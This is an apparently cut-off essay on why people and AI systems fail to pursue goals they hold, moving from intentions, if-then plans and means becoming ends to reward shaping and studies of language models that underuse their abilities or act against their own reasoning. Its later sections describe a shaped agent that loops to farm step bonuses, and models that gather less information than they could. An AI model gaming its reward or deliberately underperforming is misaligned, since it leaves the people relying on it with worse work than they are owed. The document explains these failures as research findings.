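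A person may hold a goal without pursuing it because the time to act has not come. A doctoral student does nothing about her final paperwork for years, and we can learn whether she intends to submit it only by seeing what she does when her dissertation is finished. If she then lets the deadline pass without submitting it, she wasn't only waiting for the right time.

A stronger goal can also keep someone from pursuing a goal they hold. Suppose the chemistry student spends the evening at the hospital with her brother, who has broken his leg. If the hospital sends him home early and she goes back to her book, the visit had kept her from studying. If she finds another errand instead, we should suspect that something else did.

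Some people do nothing because they doubt they could succeed. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to review a book but knows that if he accepts the invitation he will probably never write the review. He might sensibly decline, though some philosophers reply that he ought to accept and also ought to write it. We could test whether doubt is stopping him by finding a co-author who would make sure he finished. For a student who thinks she is bound to fail chemistry, the equivalent would be passing a practice exam. But doubt doesn't always prevent pursuit. Davidson describes a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies, even though he is unsure whether the last ones are legible.

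Weakness of will covers two kinds of failure. One smoker concludes that she ought to quit but decides to keep smoking, without ever intending to quit. She acts against her judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. Another smoker resolves to quit on Monday but lights a cigarette on Monday afternoon, so she fails to keep to an intention. If we took them somewhere with no cigarettes for sale, the first would probably go out of her way to find some, because she has decided to smoke, while the second might be relieved that the temptation was gone.

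When someone only claims to have a goal, removing obstacles doesn't lead them to pursue it. In Salamon's example, a woman says she wants a job because saying so keeps her friends lending her money. She wouldn't apply for one even if a friend found her a vacancy and filled in the form, but she might stop mentioning jobs if her friends stopped asking.

These tests can mislead if they remove too many obstacles. Nearly everyone who has ever wished to be a doctor would accept a medical career that required no exams and no work, so accepting it would show very little. The test should remove one obstacle and leave the usual demands in place. The test is also hard to apply to depression. If a depressed man's mood lifted and he then phoned a clinic, he may have wanted to recover all along, or his better mood may have given him the desire.

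At nine o'clock, the student with the closed book knows what to do, has no other plans, and believes that she can pass. The remaining explanations for her not reading are weakness of will and mere avowal of the goal, and the fact that she sat down to study is some evidence against mere avowal. If she had resolved to read tonight, she has failed to keep to her intention, but if she had resolved only to pass, she may never have formed an intention about tonight. Her remark that reading would be the best use of the evening doesn't show that she had resolved to read, because people can judge an action best without intending to do it.

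### Which goals allow complete inaction

A person can have a wish all her life and never do anything about it, and the same is true of a goal she only says she has. She can also have a desire and never outwardly act on it, if other desires are always stronger. Finlay adds that for the desire to be active, she must at least do something mentally, such as consider the means. She can have an intention without acting on it while its time hasn't come or no opportunity has arisen. But she can't regularly fail even to try when she remembers the intention, hasn't given it up, recognises that the time has come, knows what to do and is able to do it. One such lapse may be weakness of will, but if it happened every time, she would have no intention. If "goal" means the thing someone is currently trying to achieve, as it does for the player in the video game, she can't have one without pursuing it.

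### How much intentions change behaviour

Psychologists usually measure intentions by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I intend to do X", as Prestwich et al. (2015) explain. The answer is only what the person says about herself, so someone who agrees may have the kind of commitment Bratman describes, or may only wish she did. Studies of the "intention-behaviour gap" therefore include both people who fail to act on an intention and people who never had one.

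People's stated intentions still predict their behaviour moderately well. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined meta-analyses covering 465 studies and found an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behaviour, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation between people. After controlling for past behaviour, the correlation fell to 0.22 across 239 studies. For example, people who already exercise tend to say they intend to exercise, and then continue.

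To find out whether intentions cause behaviour, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran collected 47 experiments for *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006). In each, researchers had randomly assigned some people to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions, then compared their behaviour with that of a control group. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If both measures are normally distributed, the average treated person had stronger intentions than about 75 per cent of the control group but did more of the intended behaviour than about 64 per cent.

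The change in behaviour may not all have come from intentions. Conner and Norman report that Webb and Sheeran found 15 other experiments in which the treatment had little effect on intentions (0.07) but still had an effect of 0.20 on behaviour. The treatments may have worked partly in other ways, such as by making people more confident. But treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more (a correlation of 0.57 between the two effects). A later review of 11 experiments on exercise found a wider gap, with an effect of 0.45 on intentions and only 0.15 on behaviour.

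Some of the gap between intention and behaviour arises because people change their minds. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions had stayed stable and at 0.27 among those whose intentions had not. Someone who intends on Monday to study on Friday but drops the idea by Wednesday hasn't failed to act on her intention, because she no longer has it on Friday.

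### If-then plans

Peter Gollwitzer distinguished a goal intention, such as "I intend to pass chemistry", from an implementation intention, which specifies when, where and how to act. An implementation intention is usually an if-then plan, such as "If I have finished the washing-up, then I will sit at my desk and open the book at chapter seven."

Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) combined 94 tests of such plans, involving more than 8,000 people, and found that they improved goal achievement (d = 0.65). In one experiment, 92 per cent of women who planned when, where and how they would make an appointment for cervical screening were screened, compared with 69 per cent of those who made no plan. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer's *The when and how of planning* (2025) combined 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the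 outcome was a thought, a feeling or a behaviour. Plans worked better when they had an if-then format, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

Gollwitzer and his colleagues think if-then plans work by linking a situation to an action. Someone who has made a plan notices the situation more quickly and begins the action without deliberating. A habit also links a situation to an action, but only after long repetition. If-then plans have helped even people with little attention to spare, including patients going through heroin withdrawal.

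On this explanation, the student doesn't need to find chemistry more appealing to benefit from a plan. When the washing-up is done, she can open the book without considering whether she feels like it. *Mechanisms of implementation intention effects* (Webb and Sheeran, 2008) combined 66 tests and found that making a plan had a negligible effect on how strongly people intended to reach their goal or how confident they were of reaching it. This is good evidence that plans don't work by increasing commitment. It is less direct evidence about appeal, since a person could come to like a task more without intending it more strongly. But if plans don't make tasks more appealing either, a person can act without feeling a link between the means and the end.

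The student does need to want the result. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005), in *The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions*, asked 85 British undergraduates how many hours they intended to study on their own over the next week. They randomly chose some to write down when and where they would study each day. A week later, all the students reported how much they had studied. Planning helped those with strong intentions to study but not those with weak ones.

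The researchers had assigned the plans at random but not the intentions, so the students who intended to study most may have differed in other ways. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore activated either a relevant or a neutral goal without the participants' awareness, and plans improved performance only when the goal was relevant. Psychologists have had trouble repeating many experiments that rely on unconscious prompts, so this result needs some caution. But both experiments suggest that an if-then plan depends on a person's existing motivation for the end, even when the means has no appeal of its own.

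People occasionally carry out a plan when they don't mean to. Sheeran and his co-authors retell the story of a man who decided to buy a magazine at the end of the day and pictured the shelves where he would look for it. Soon afterwards, while crossing the street nearby, he found himself at the newsstand and only then remembered that he had meant to come later.

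## Turning a means into an end

An if-then plan can get the student to open her book, but she may like the reading no better on the fiftieth evening than on the first. If ends attract people more than means do, she could try to want to learn chemistry for its own sake. Then she would no longer have to rely on her wish to be a doctor to study each night. People do come to want means for their own sake, often without intending to. It is less clear whether they can do this on purpose, or whether they should.

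### Money and virtue

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill observes that money is originally no more desirable than a pile of shiny pebbles. People want it for what it buys. But they associate it so strongly with getting what they want that some come to want the money itself. They would rather have it than spend it, and their desire for it can keep growing even as they lose interest in the things it could buy.

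Mill thought this tendency was mostly good, because people would have few sources of happiness if they could enjoy only what satisfied their original desires. He wanted them to love virtue for its own sake too, and as strongly as possible. He argued that a love of money, power or fame can make someone harmful to others, but that nothing makes a person more useful to them than a love of virtue.

Mill also had to explain how people could want money or virtue for its own sake, because he held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He answered that these things had become parts of their happiness. The philosopher G. E. Moore ridiculed this in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins can't be part of a feeling. Moore accused Mill of breaking down the distinction between means and ends that Mill's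 own theory depended on.

A defender could say that the miser's happiness includes his pleasure in owning the coins rather than the coins themselves, but then the money is again a means, now to that pleasure. Mill comes close to accepting this when he says that someone who loves virtue for its own sake would stop wanting it if having it gave him no pleasure and lacking it gave him no pain. Moore's objection is serious for Mill's theory of value, but it doesn't refute the observation about misers.

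### Functional autonomy

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that most adult motives develop like the miser's. Psychologists of his time usually traced every motive to a few instincts or needs everyone is born with. Allport agreed that motives begin this way but thought they later become independent, just as a grown tree no longer gets food from its seed. He called this functional autonomy.

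In one of Allport's examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living, and years later, as a wealthy banker, he still longs for the sea. In another, a musician masters his instrument because someone insulted his playing, and he goes on loving it long after insults have stopped bothering him. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his high standards lose him money. A college student takes a subject because it is compulsory, because it pleases his parents, or because the class meets at a convenient hour, and he ends up absorbed in it, perhaps for life.

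Allport supports these examples with experiments. Rats that would learn a task only when hungry often kept doing it once they were full. Industrial workers who sped up for a special incentive kept up the faster pace after it ended. In another study, a researcher coated rats' ears with a substance that made the rats clean and scratch them. A month later the ears looked healthy under a microscope, but the rats still scratched them a lot. These results show that behaviour can outlast its original cause, as habits do, but not that the rats wanted to scratch.

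The banker does seem to want the sea, but he may still get or expect some reward from it. Behaviourists, who explained motives by conditioning, suggested that an angler who has always fished on fine June days might feel like fishing whenever the weather or the calendar reminds him of those days. Allport replied that this makes people's interests depend on chance reminders. People with a strong interest look for things connected with it. Those who care about art notice and remember more of the art items in a newspaper. This is a good reply to the idea that reminders explain everything, but the interest might still depend on pleasure in the activity itself. The banker may miss the excitement of sailing, and the musician may enjoy playing well.

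Of Allport's examples, the hardest for this objection to explain is a mother who didn't want her child. At first she looks after him because she fears the neighbours' criticism or the law, but in time she comes to love him. He grows up to be a criminal who drains her money and her health, yet she stands by him. A critic could say that she stays because she would feel worse if she abandoned him. But almost anyone who wants something would be unhappy to give it up. If avoiding that unhappiness is treated as a hidden reward, no example could count against the objection.

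The student doesn't need to settle this dispute. If she came to read chemistry for the pleasure of solving problems, that pleasure could keep her reading even if she no longer wanted to be a doctor. A run of dull chapters might still end her interest.

The psychologist William McDougall raised a different problem. If practice turned means into ends, people should feel most motivated to do what they have practised most, such as walking and getting dressed. Allport answered that a skill motivates people only while they are still learning it. A new driver is eager to master the car but loses that eagerness once driving becomes automatic. Art and science can hold someone's interest for life because nobody ever finishes them.

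This would explain why the man who wants chocolate doesn't love his car keys, though he has picked them up thousands of times. Chemistry is more likely to become an end, because the student won't run out of things to understand. Allport also cites experiments in which people went back to an interrupted task even when they met considerable opposition. The urge to finish might therefore bring her back to a chapter she has begun, but it can't get her to start a new one.

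### Internalisation

People can also make an activity their own without turning it into an end. Ryan and Deci call this internalisation, and in self-determination theory they distinguish four kinds of extrinsic motivation, from the least internalised to the most:

- **External regulation:** the student reads because her mother will stop paying her rent if she fails.
- **Introjection:** nobody is pressing her, but she would feel guilty or ashamed if she didn't read.
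- **Identification:** she reads because she herself thinks chemistry is important for the career she has chosen.
- **Integration:** she has also brought that judgement into line with her other values, so that studying fits her idea of the person she wants to be.

Psychologists often call these stages, but a person doesn't have to go through them in order. She could start at identification if she saw the point of chemistry from the beginning.

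Even integrated motivation is extrinsic, so the student can fully endorse the work and still drop it without regret once it stops being useful. Internalisation therefore gives people some of what they hope to gain by turning a means into an end, while keeping the means tied to its purpose.

Ryan and Deci describe a 1989 study in which Richard Ryan and James Connell asked schoolchildren why they did things such as homework. Children who worked mainly because of outside pressure showed less interest and effort. Those who worked out of guilt or shame tried harder but were more anxious and coped worse with failure. Children who personally valued the work enjoyed school more and coped better. These are correlations, and children who already do well may find it easier to value homework.

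It is less certain that identification keeps people going. Identifying with an activity involves thinking it important, but how important people considered their New Year's resolutions didn't predict whether they kept them, while enjoyment did. Importance ratings are a crude measure of internalisation, since someone may call a resolution important out of guilt. Still, the result suggests that the student could fully endorse studying chemistry and not open the book.

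### The aspiring rock star

Nate Soares, who writes about rationality, recommends going further. In Minding Our Way's *Dark Arts of Rationality*, he imagines a young woman who wants the fame, money and lifestyle of a rock star, in a world where success depends only on merit, so she has to make very good music. While music is only a means, she schedules sitar practice, cuts corners, and spends her free time dreaming about being famous, and her songs are trite. When making good music becomes one of her terminal goals, she plays in every spare hour because she wants to, and her songs become moving. Soares concludes that she should adopt music as a terminal goal in order to become a star.

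He uses "terminal goal" to mean something that feels like an end, such as an activity people do in their free time and don't need to justify. The woman therefore doesn't have to change her considered view of what matters in life, so his proposal is more modest than it sounds. This definition also makes the example less informative. She doesn't much like playing in the first version but loves it in the second, so her enjoyment may explain the better songs, whatever she regards as the end. The resolution studies somewhat support that explanation.

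Soares also argues that even a perfectly consistent person could have reason to change her ends. Suppose a powerful being offers to achieve one of her goals if she replaces it with a new one that takes less time and effort. She should accept, because the old goal will be achieved and she will have more time for her others. The argument works, but it depends on the being's guarantee. The musician has no such guarantee that she will become famous if she stops aiming at fame, since she might fall in love with a kind of sitar music that has no audience.

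Soares answers that she can keep both goals. People are good at being inconsistent, he writes, so she can treat music as an end in one mental compartment while knowing in another that it is a means. He admits that he had mostly avoided changing his own goals in this way. In a note he added later, he disowns the essay and says that people can get the same benefits without deceiving themselves.

The later note seems right, at least about the musician. Liking to play doesn't require her to believe anything false. A person can run because she enjoys it and because it keeps her healthy, and she can know that she has both reasons.

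### Choosing an end because it is useful

*Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) argues that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. On this view, she can coherently adopt an end for the sake of something else and still pursue it for itself.

His main example is Kate, a surgeon. If she does it only for prestige and stops caring about prestige, she no longer has any reason to be a surgeon. But suppose that as a teenager she had no idea what to do with her life and badly wanted a career to devote herself to. She chose surgery to satisfy that want and now pursues it for its own sake. Her search for a career is over, but her reasons for being a surgeon don't depend on it. Schmidtz calls the goal of acquiring ends a maieutic end, after Socrates' "midwifery", his method of helping students give birth to their own ideas.

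Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, but Schmidtz denies that she must still be pursuing it for that reason, though he accepts that some people do. He values his car all the time but has to pursue it only if the brake fails and it rolls down the hill. Similarly, Kate can keep valuing a career without having to look for one. He also points out that a love of writing can help someone get a university job. A person could cultivate that love partly for the job and still want to write after retiring.

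Another of his examples is closer to the chemistry student's situation. Someone might be healthier if she ate broccoli for its taste than if she ate it for her health, so her health gives her a reason to acquire the taste. This reason lasts only as long as she cares about her health, unlike Kate's reasons for being a surgeon, which survive the end of her search for a career. Similarly, as long as the student wants to be a doctor, she has a reason to come to love chemistry. Once she loves it, though, she may continue to love it after that reason is gone.

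According to Schmidtz, people usually grow into an end step by step, much as they come to love someone. He thinks they grow more readily into choices they made themselves than into choices others made for them. The student may have more trouble growing into medicine if her mother chose it for her. He also thinks an end should be difficult enough to absorb a person but within her ability. In one version of Kate's story, she loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends can't bear to listen, so playing can't give her the sense of competence she gets from surgery.

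A post by Philosophy Talk, an American radio programme, suggests that people often need some skill before they can enjoy an activity. Its author imagines taking up tennis to share a hobby with a partner, and starting to enjoy it only when good enough to keep a rally going. The author also runs to become someone who enjoys running, but so far hates it. Likewise, a student who is lost on page two may have to read a lot of chemistry for the sake of medicine before she can enjoy any of it.

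### Desiring at will

In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram argues that nobody can acquire a desire simply by deciding to have it. Shemmer (2005), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, explains that Millgram's target is instrumentalism, here the view that a desire gives a person a reason to act without needing support from any other fact. The argument has three steps:

1. If desires needed no support, a person could rationally want whatever she liked, whenever she liked.
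2. She can't.
3. Desires must therefore depend on something else, as beliefs do. Millgram thinks they depend on feelings of pleasure, which indicate what is worth wanting.

An instrumentalist might answer that human brains just happen to lack the ability to produce desires on demand. Millgram responds by imagining a pill that supplies this ability. Suppose the student takes one to make herself want to read chemistry. She still expects no pleasure from reading it and sees nothing new in its favour. Millgram thinks acting on whatever the pill had produced would seem crazy to her. A desire is partly something a person takes as a reason to act, so the pill can't have given her one.

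Sydney Shoemaker replied that if people could change their taste for broccoli at will, they could also change their desire to eat it, so the obstacle is only a fact about human psychology. Shemmer thinks this reply concedes too much, because the new taste in Shoemaker's case justifies the new desire, and Millgram says that something must justify it.

Shemmer himself replies that we can't tell whether someone should act on what the pill produces until we know whether it is a real desire. If it is, it gives her a reason. If it isn't, the pill doesn't work, but people might have other ways of producing desires. He regards desiring at will as one more kind of action, which a rational person would perform only when her other desires gave her reason to. This would help explain why people don't acquire desires at random.

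The second step of Millgram's argument is the most open to doubt. People often act on an urge even when they know that an advertisement caused it, and they don't feel crazy for doing so. Even if Millgram is right, he rules out only the direct method. The student could still do things that make chemistry more pleasant and let the desire follow. Mill recommends strengthening a weak will to be virtuous in the same way, by first getting the person to think of virtue as pleasant, or of its absence as painful. He expects habit to keep her acting well later, without any thought of pleasure.

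### When the purpose is lost

When a means has become an end in itself, people can also keep pursuing it after its original purpose is gone. A miser keeps collecting money when there is nothing left he wants to buy. Allport describes a businessman, already rich, who ruins his health and sometimes even his fortune to carry on his plans. Soares applies the term "lost purpose" to people who act as if having a job were an end in itself and then seem aimless once they have found one.

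A person can also lose sight of a purpose while thinking she is still serving it. Suppose the student first wants to pass her exams so that she can become a good doctor. After three years, she may want only to pass. She memorises model answers, skips whatever the examiners never ask about, and forgets most of the rest over the summer. She would still believe she was working towards medicine, and her marks would seem to support that belief.

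A motive can outlast its purpose without doing harm. The banker loses nothing by longing for the sea, and the workman's customers benefit from standards that no longer pay. Mill wanted people to love virtue even when it did none of its usual good, because others need to be able to rely on them.

Schmidtz worries that a chess grandmaster may find chess supremely important partly because he is losing the ability to care about anything else. The grandmaster is satisfied, but he might have had more to live for, and if he ever tires of chess he will have nothing. Schmidtz adds that this needn't happen to everyone with a single passion. The mathematician Paul Erdős had no home, job or hobbies, but he lived to 83 and published about 1,500 papers.

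### Three arrangements for the student

A student who wants to become a doctor could know that chemistry leads to medicine and still not find it appealing. Chemistry could also appeal to her as part of becoming a doctor, and lose that appeal if she stopped wanting to be one. Or she could want to learn chemistry for its own sake.

| | Pull of tonight's reading | If medical schools drop chemistry | How her effort is likely to go wrong |
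|---|---|---|---|
| Known link only | Weak, so she relies on plans and deadlines | She can stop the same day | She puts off work that she still needs to do |
| Felt link | Stronger, while medicine attracts her | The reading loses its appeal | She prefers whatever feels medical, whether or not it helps |
| Independent end | Probably strongest, if she enjoys it | She may keep reading | She studies chemistry when she needs to study physics |

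The felt link looks like the best compromise, but it has the least evidence behind it. The closest evidence comes from the salt-deprived rats, which were attracted to the lever only while they needed salt. In people, however, a picture associated with popcorn made them work for popcorn even after they had lost their appetite for it. A felt link might be just as slow to respond when someone stops wanting the end. It could also respond to the appeal of the end rather than the usefulness of the means. If the student's chemistry mark were already safe and she were failing physics, medicine would attract her as much as ever, and so might chemistry, even though she needed to study physics.

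Her choice should depend on how likely her plans are to change. If she is going to need chemistry for years, being slow to notice that it has become useless would do her little harm, while having too little motivation to study it could keep her out of medicine. If she is unsure about medicine, she has more reason to keep her interest in chemistry tied to it. Even then, an independent interest wouldn't necessarily be wasted, because she could become a chemist if she gave up medicine.

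### Whether a means should appeal as much as its end

Soares writes that, ideally, people would be as motivated to carry out instrumental goals as terminal ones. One good reason is that people fail to get things they badly want because the steps don't motivate them. Another is that the steps take up much of a person's life. The student will spend thousands of hours studying before she treats a patient on her own, and if only the result appeals to her, that time will be mostly a burden. Mill's remark that people would have few sources of happiness if they never came to enjoy their means applies to her.

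Studying one chapter of a textbook adds very little to a student's chances of becoming a doctor. If it appealed to her as much as the whole career, she might stay at her desk while her brother was in hospital with a broken leg. If every means appealed as much as its end, it would also be harder to choose between means, because a long, expensive route would feel as good as a short, cheap one. And some means ought to stay unpleasant. A surgeon may have to amputate a leg to save a patient, but we would worry about one who found the amputation as appealing as the patient's recovery.

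Someone who agrees with Soares could reply that a means should take on its end's appeal only in proportion to how much it helps achieve that end. Tonight's chapter would then appeal to the student slightly, enough to outweigh small distractions. But people give extra weight to immediate effort, so if the chapter's appeal exactly matched its usefulness, the effort of reading could still outweigh it every evening. The student would do better to like chemistry a little more than its usefulness alone justifies.

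## Instrumental and terminal goals in AI systems

A little extra liking for chemistry would help the student because people give immediate effort too much weight, a fault that a machine need not share. AI researchers often reason about an ideal planner, an imaginary agent that calculates the expected utility of every available plan and carries out the one with the highest. It applies the formula from Yudkowsky's penicillin example without error. Real AI systems, however, get their behaviour from training, and in experiments some have done less towards a goal than they could.

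### The ideal planner

Suppose the planner has the student's ends and beliefs, so that tonight's reading is again worth 2 on a scale where the career is worth 100. If the effort subtracts 1.5, reading is still better than not reading by 0.5, so the planner reads. It would also read if the margin were a thousandth of that, because only the ranking of the options affects its choice. A person can be distracted by a phone on the desk even when reading has a slight advantage.

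Making chemistry attractive in itself would only distort the planner's choices. If we gave the reading an extra value of 5, the planner would keep reading chemistry on some evenings when physics would help the career more.

Even an ideal planner skips many useful steps. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their ends, but someone may reasonably choose not to spend the time it would take to earn it. Gallow's imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, might want only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring money or improving her own intelligence would just delay the delivery, so ignoring these means wouldn't show that she lacks motivation.

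Even a perfectly rational agent may be unable to rely on its later self. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia wants only paperclips. A predictor has studied her program and predicted whether she will hand over one paperclip at the second stage of a game. If the prediction was that she would, the predictor has already given her 100. At the first stage, she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. Gallow assumes that Sia always picks the act she would be gladdest to learn she had picked. If she hasn't heard the prediction, she hands over the one paperclip, because doing so is a sign that she has the 100. If she has heard it, she would learn nothing new from handing one over, so she keeps it. The predictor will have foreseen this and given her nothing.

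On the orthodox view, Sia should therefore give up the 90 paperclips, which leaves her with 9. On a rival view, she should choose the best plan at the start and keep to it. She would then listen to the prediction, hand over one paperclip anyway, and end with 99. The student who plans to study but watches a film instead breaks her plan because she discounts hyperbolically. Sia doesn't discount at all, but she also can't rely on her later self to keep to her plan.

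### Rewarding the steps

Engineers can rarely build anything close to an ideal planner, because there are too many possible futures to check. In reinforcement learning, they let a system try actions and adjust it so that actions followed by reward become more likely. If the reward comes only at the end of a long sequence, the early steps gain value slowly, for example in temporal-difference learning. Reward shaping speeds this up by adding rewards along the way, but if these are poorly chosen, the system can get more reward from the steps than from reaching the goal.

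Suppose a robot has to take five steps along a corridor to reach a reward of 10. The engineers add a bonus of 1 for every step forward and no penalty for a step back. Without discounting, a robot that walks straight to the end collects 15. A robot that steps forward and back twenty times collects 20 without reaching the end, and it could continue indefinitely. CFAR's student with the jellybeans had a similar problem, since she could reach the end of every paragraph without understanding any of them.

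Potential-based shaping avoids this. The engineers give each situation s a number, Φ(s), for how promising it is, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Let γ be 1 and let Φ be the number of steps the robot has completed. A step forward then earns 1 and a step back costs 1, so the bonuses around any loop add up to zero.

The method also works with discounting. If we discount each bonus back to the start of a route of T steps and add them up, every Φ in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is

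γ^T × Φ(end) − Φ(start)

If the engineers set Φ to zero wherever a route can end, the bonuses total −Φ(start) on every route. They therefore can't change which plan is best, so an ideal planner would behave the same with or without them.

Shaping rewards, which engineers add for intermediate progress, can change the behaviour of an agent with limited foresight. Suppose an agent can see only one move ahead in a chain of five steps, with a reward of 1 at the end and a discount factor, γ, of 0.9. At the start, it sees no reward for either stepping forward or standing still. Engineers can then assign each position a potential, Φ, and add a reward for each move equal to γ times the Φ of the new position minus the Φ of the old one. If Φ is the value of the best next step once learning has settled, it is 0.656 at the start and 0.729 after the first step. Stepping forward then earns 0.9 × 0.729 −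 0.656, which is almost exactly 0, while standing still earns 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.656, which is about −0.066. The agent therefore steps forward, and similar calculations favour stepping forward at each later position until it reaches the end. To set Φ this way, however, the engineers must already know roughly how valuable each position is, which is much of what they wanted the agent to learn.

Designers may even benefit from rewarding a means in a way that changes which plan is best. If an agent could plan perfectly, no reward would serve the designers better than one for exactly what they wanted. But an agent that looks only a few moves ahead, or explores too little, will often miss what they want, and rewarding a useful means may bring them more of it. Animals are a natural example, since one that could calculate how each meal would affect its number of descendants would not need to enjoy food.

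Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested such a reward on language models. In their main task, a model gets fifty presses on a set of buttons, each of which yields random amounts around its own average. The model must try different buttons to find the good ones, though each trial may yield less than the best button found so far. Google's Gemma2 models tended to settle on a button early. With ten buttons, the largest model tried only about 65 per cent of them.

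The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train models on the models' own written reasoning and the rewards they earned. Adding 1 to the reward for each button a model hadn't tried before raised the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 per cent and brought the results closer to those of a near-optimal algorithm. A model can collect this bonus only once per button, so it can't gain more by pressing the same buttons again. The bonus does distort the last few presses, when there is little time left to use anything a new button might reveal. Having the agent try every button at the start was simpler and worked best.

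### Whether language models use their abilities

A system can fail at a task because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

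(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose random stacking produces towers averaging 15 centimetres, and a model that made full use of its abilities would average 17. If the model averages 16.5, its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower using two blocks from a set of three, four or five. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10 per cent, so repeated readings gave a better estimate. In a second task, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build those towers,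 while one action in five went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

To estimate the score a model would get if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each part of the task separately. For example, they asked a model only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it measured every block that accurately.

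Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when finding a height was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it took no more and built towers that weren't the best available.

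The pattern resembles how Shaddy and Fishbach's readers spent less time on an article when they thought it was only preparation for another. It may be better justified in the models' case, because building the tallest tower requires only identifying the two tallest blocks. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two tallest-looking blocks four times each and the other two once each, and it built the best tower. Taking fewer measurements is sensible when it doesn't affect the result, but most models that measured less also arranged the blocks less well than they could have.

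The longer text of the larger task might also have confused the models. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the main cause. Poor planning probably wasn't either, because the logs showed that the models nearly always had the right approach.

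Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at gathering information when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it stayed well below what its abilities allowed. Everitt and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would compete with measuring carefully. If so, the models were trading the goal in the prompt against other things that training had rewarded. They would then be more like the man who keeps his commemorative quarters and goes without a soda than the student who judges reading best and doesn't read.

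### Reasoning one way and acting another

A closer parallel to the student would be a model that works out the best action and then does something else. Schmied and colleagues looked for this by asking the 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 model to choose between buttons using a standard method, which gives a button a higher score if its average payout is higher or if the model has tried it less. The model had to write out the method, calculate the scores, and press the button with the highest score.

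The model's calculation identified the right button 87 per cent of the time, but the model pressed that button in only 21 per cent of those cases. In 58 per cent, it pressed the highest-scoring button it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 64 per cent.) Delay can't explain the failure, and neither can effort, since every button was equally easy to press. The model seems to have had a strong tendency to repeat what had worked, often despite its own calculation.

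*PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar test on smaller models, with three options. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct identified the best option in 13.7 per cent of its decisions and chose it in 41.6 per cent of those. A model that the researchers had trained to read scientific papers did a little better, at 16.5 and 50.3 per cent. A random choice would match correct reasoning a third of the time, so the link between reasoning and action was weak in both models. Their larger problem was that they seldom identified the best option.

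Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure the gap from inside a model. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through a small grid in which it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. From the network's internal activity, they estimated where the model represented itself as being. From its moves, they estimated how much it favoured each position. They then compared the move it made with the best move given those estimates:

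gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 when it could write out its reasoning first. The researchers could read the model's position from its activity less accurately after it had reasoned, so the improvement did not come from a clearer representation of its position.

These figures depend on how well the researchers could infer what the model favoured. Their estimate predicted 29.2 per cent of moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four directions. Some of the gap before reasoning may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's preferences. The researchers also fitted the two sets of preferences separately, which makes the gaps harder to compare.

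Three examples need no such estimate. In each, the model walked into a wall although, when asked in a separate run, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. Because the runs were separate, the information may have played no part in the original decision. Similarly, the student can explain why the exam matters when a friend asks, but that doesn't show she was thinking about it at eight o'clock.

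The model's written reasoning did affect its moves. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model tended to follow it. Yet its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so it had in effect decided before writing much of the text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports more favourable results for an agent in a similar grid, whose actions were broadly consistent with its internal representations.

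All these models are smaller or older than the leading systems of October 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what those systems do. The results still show that a system can produce the right reasoning and act against it, and we don't have to assume that it feels reluctant.

### Whether trained systems have separate goals

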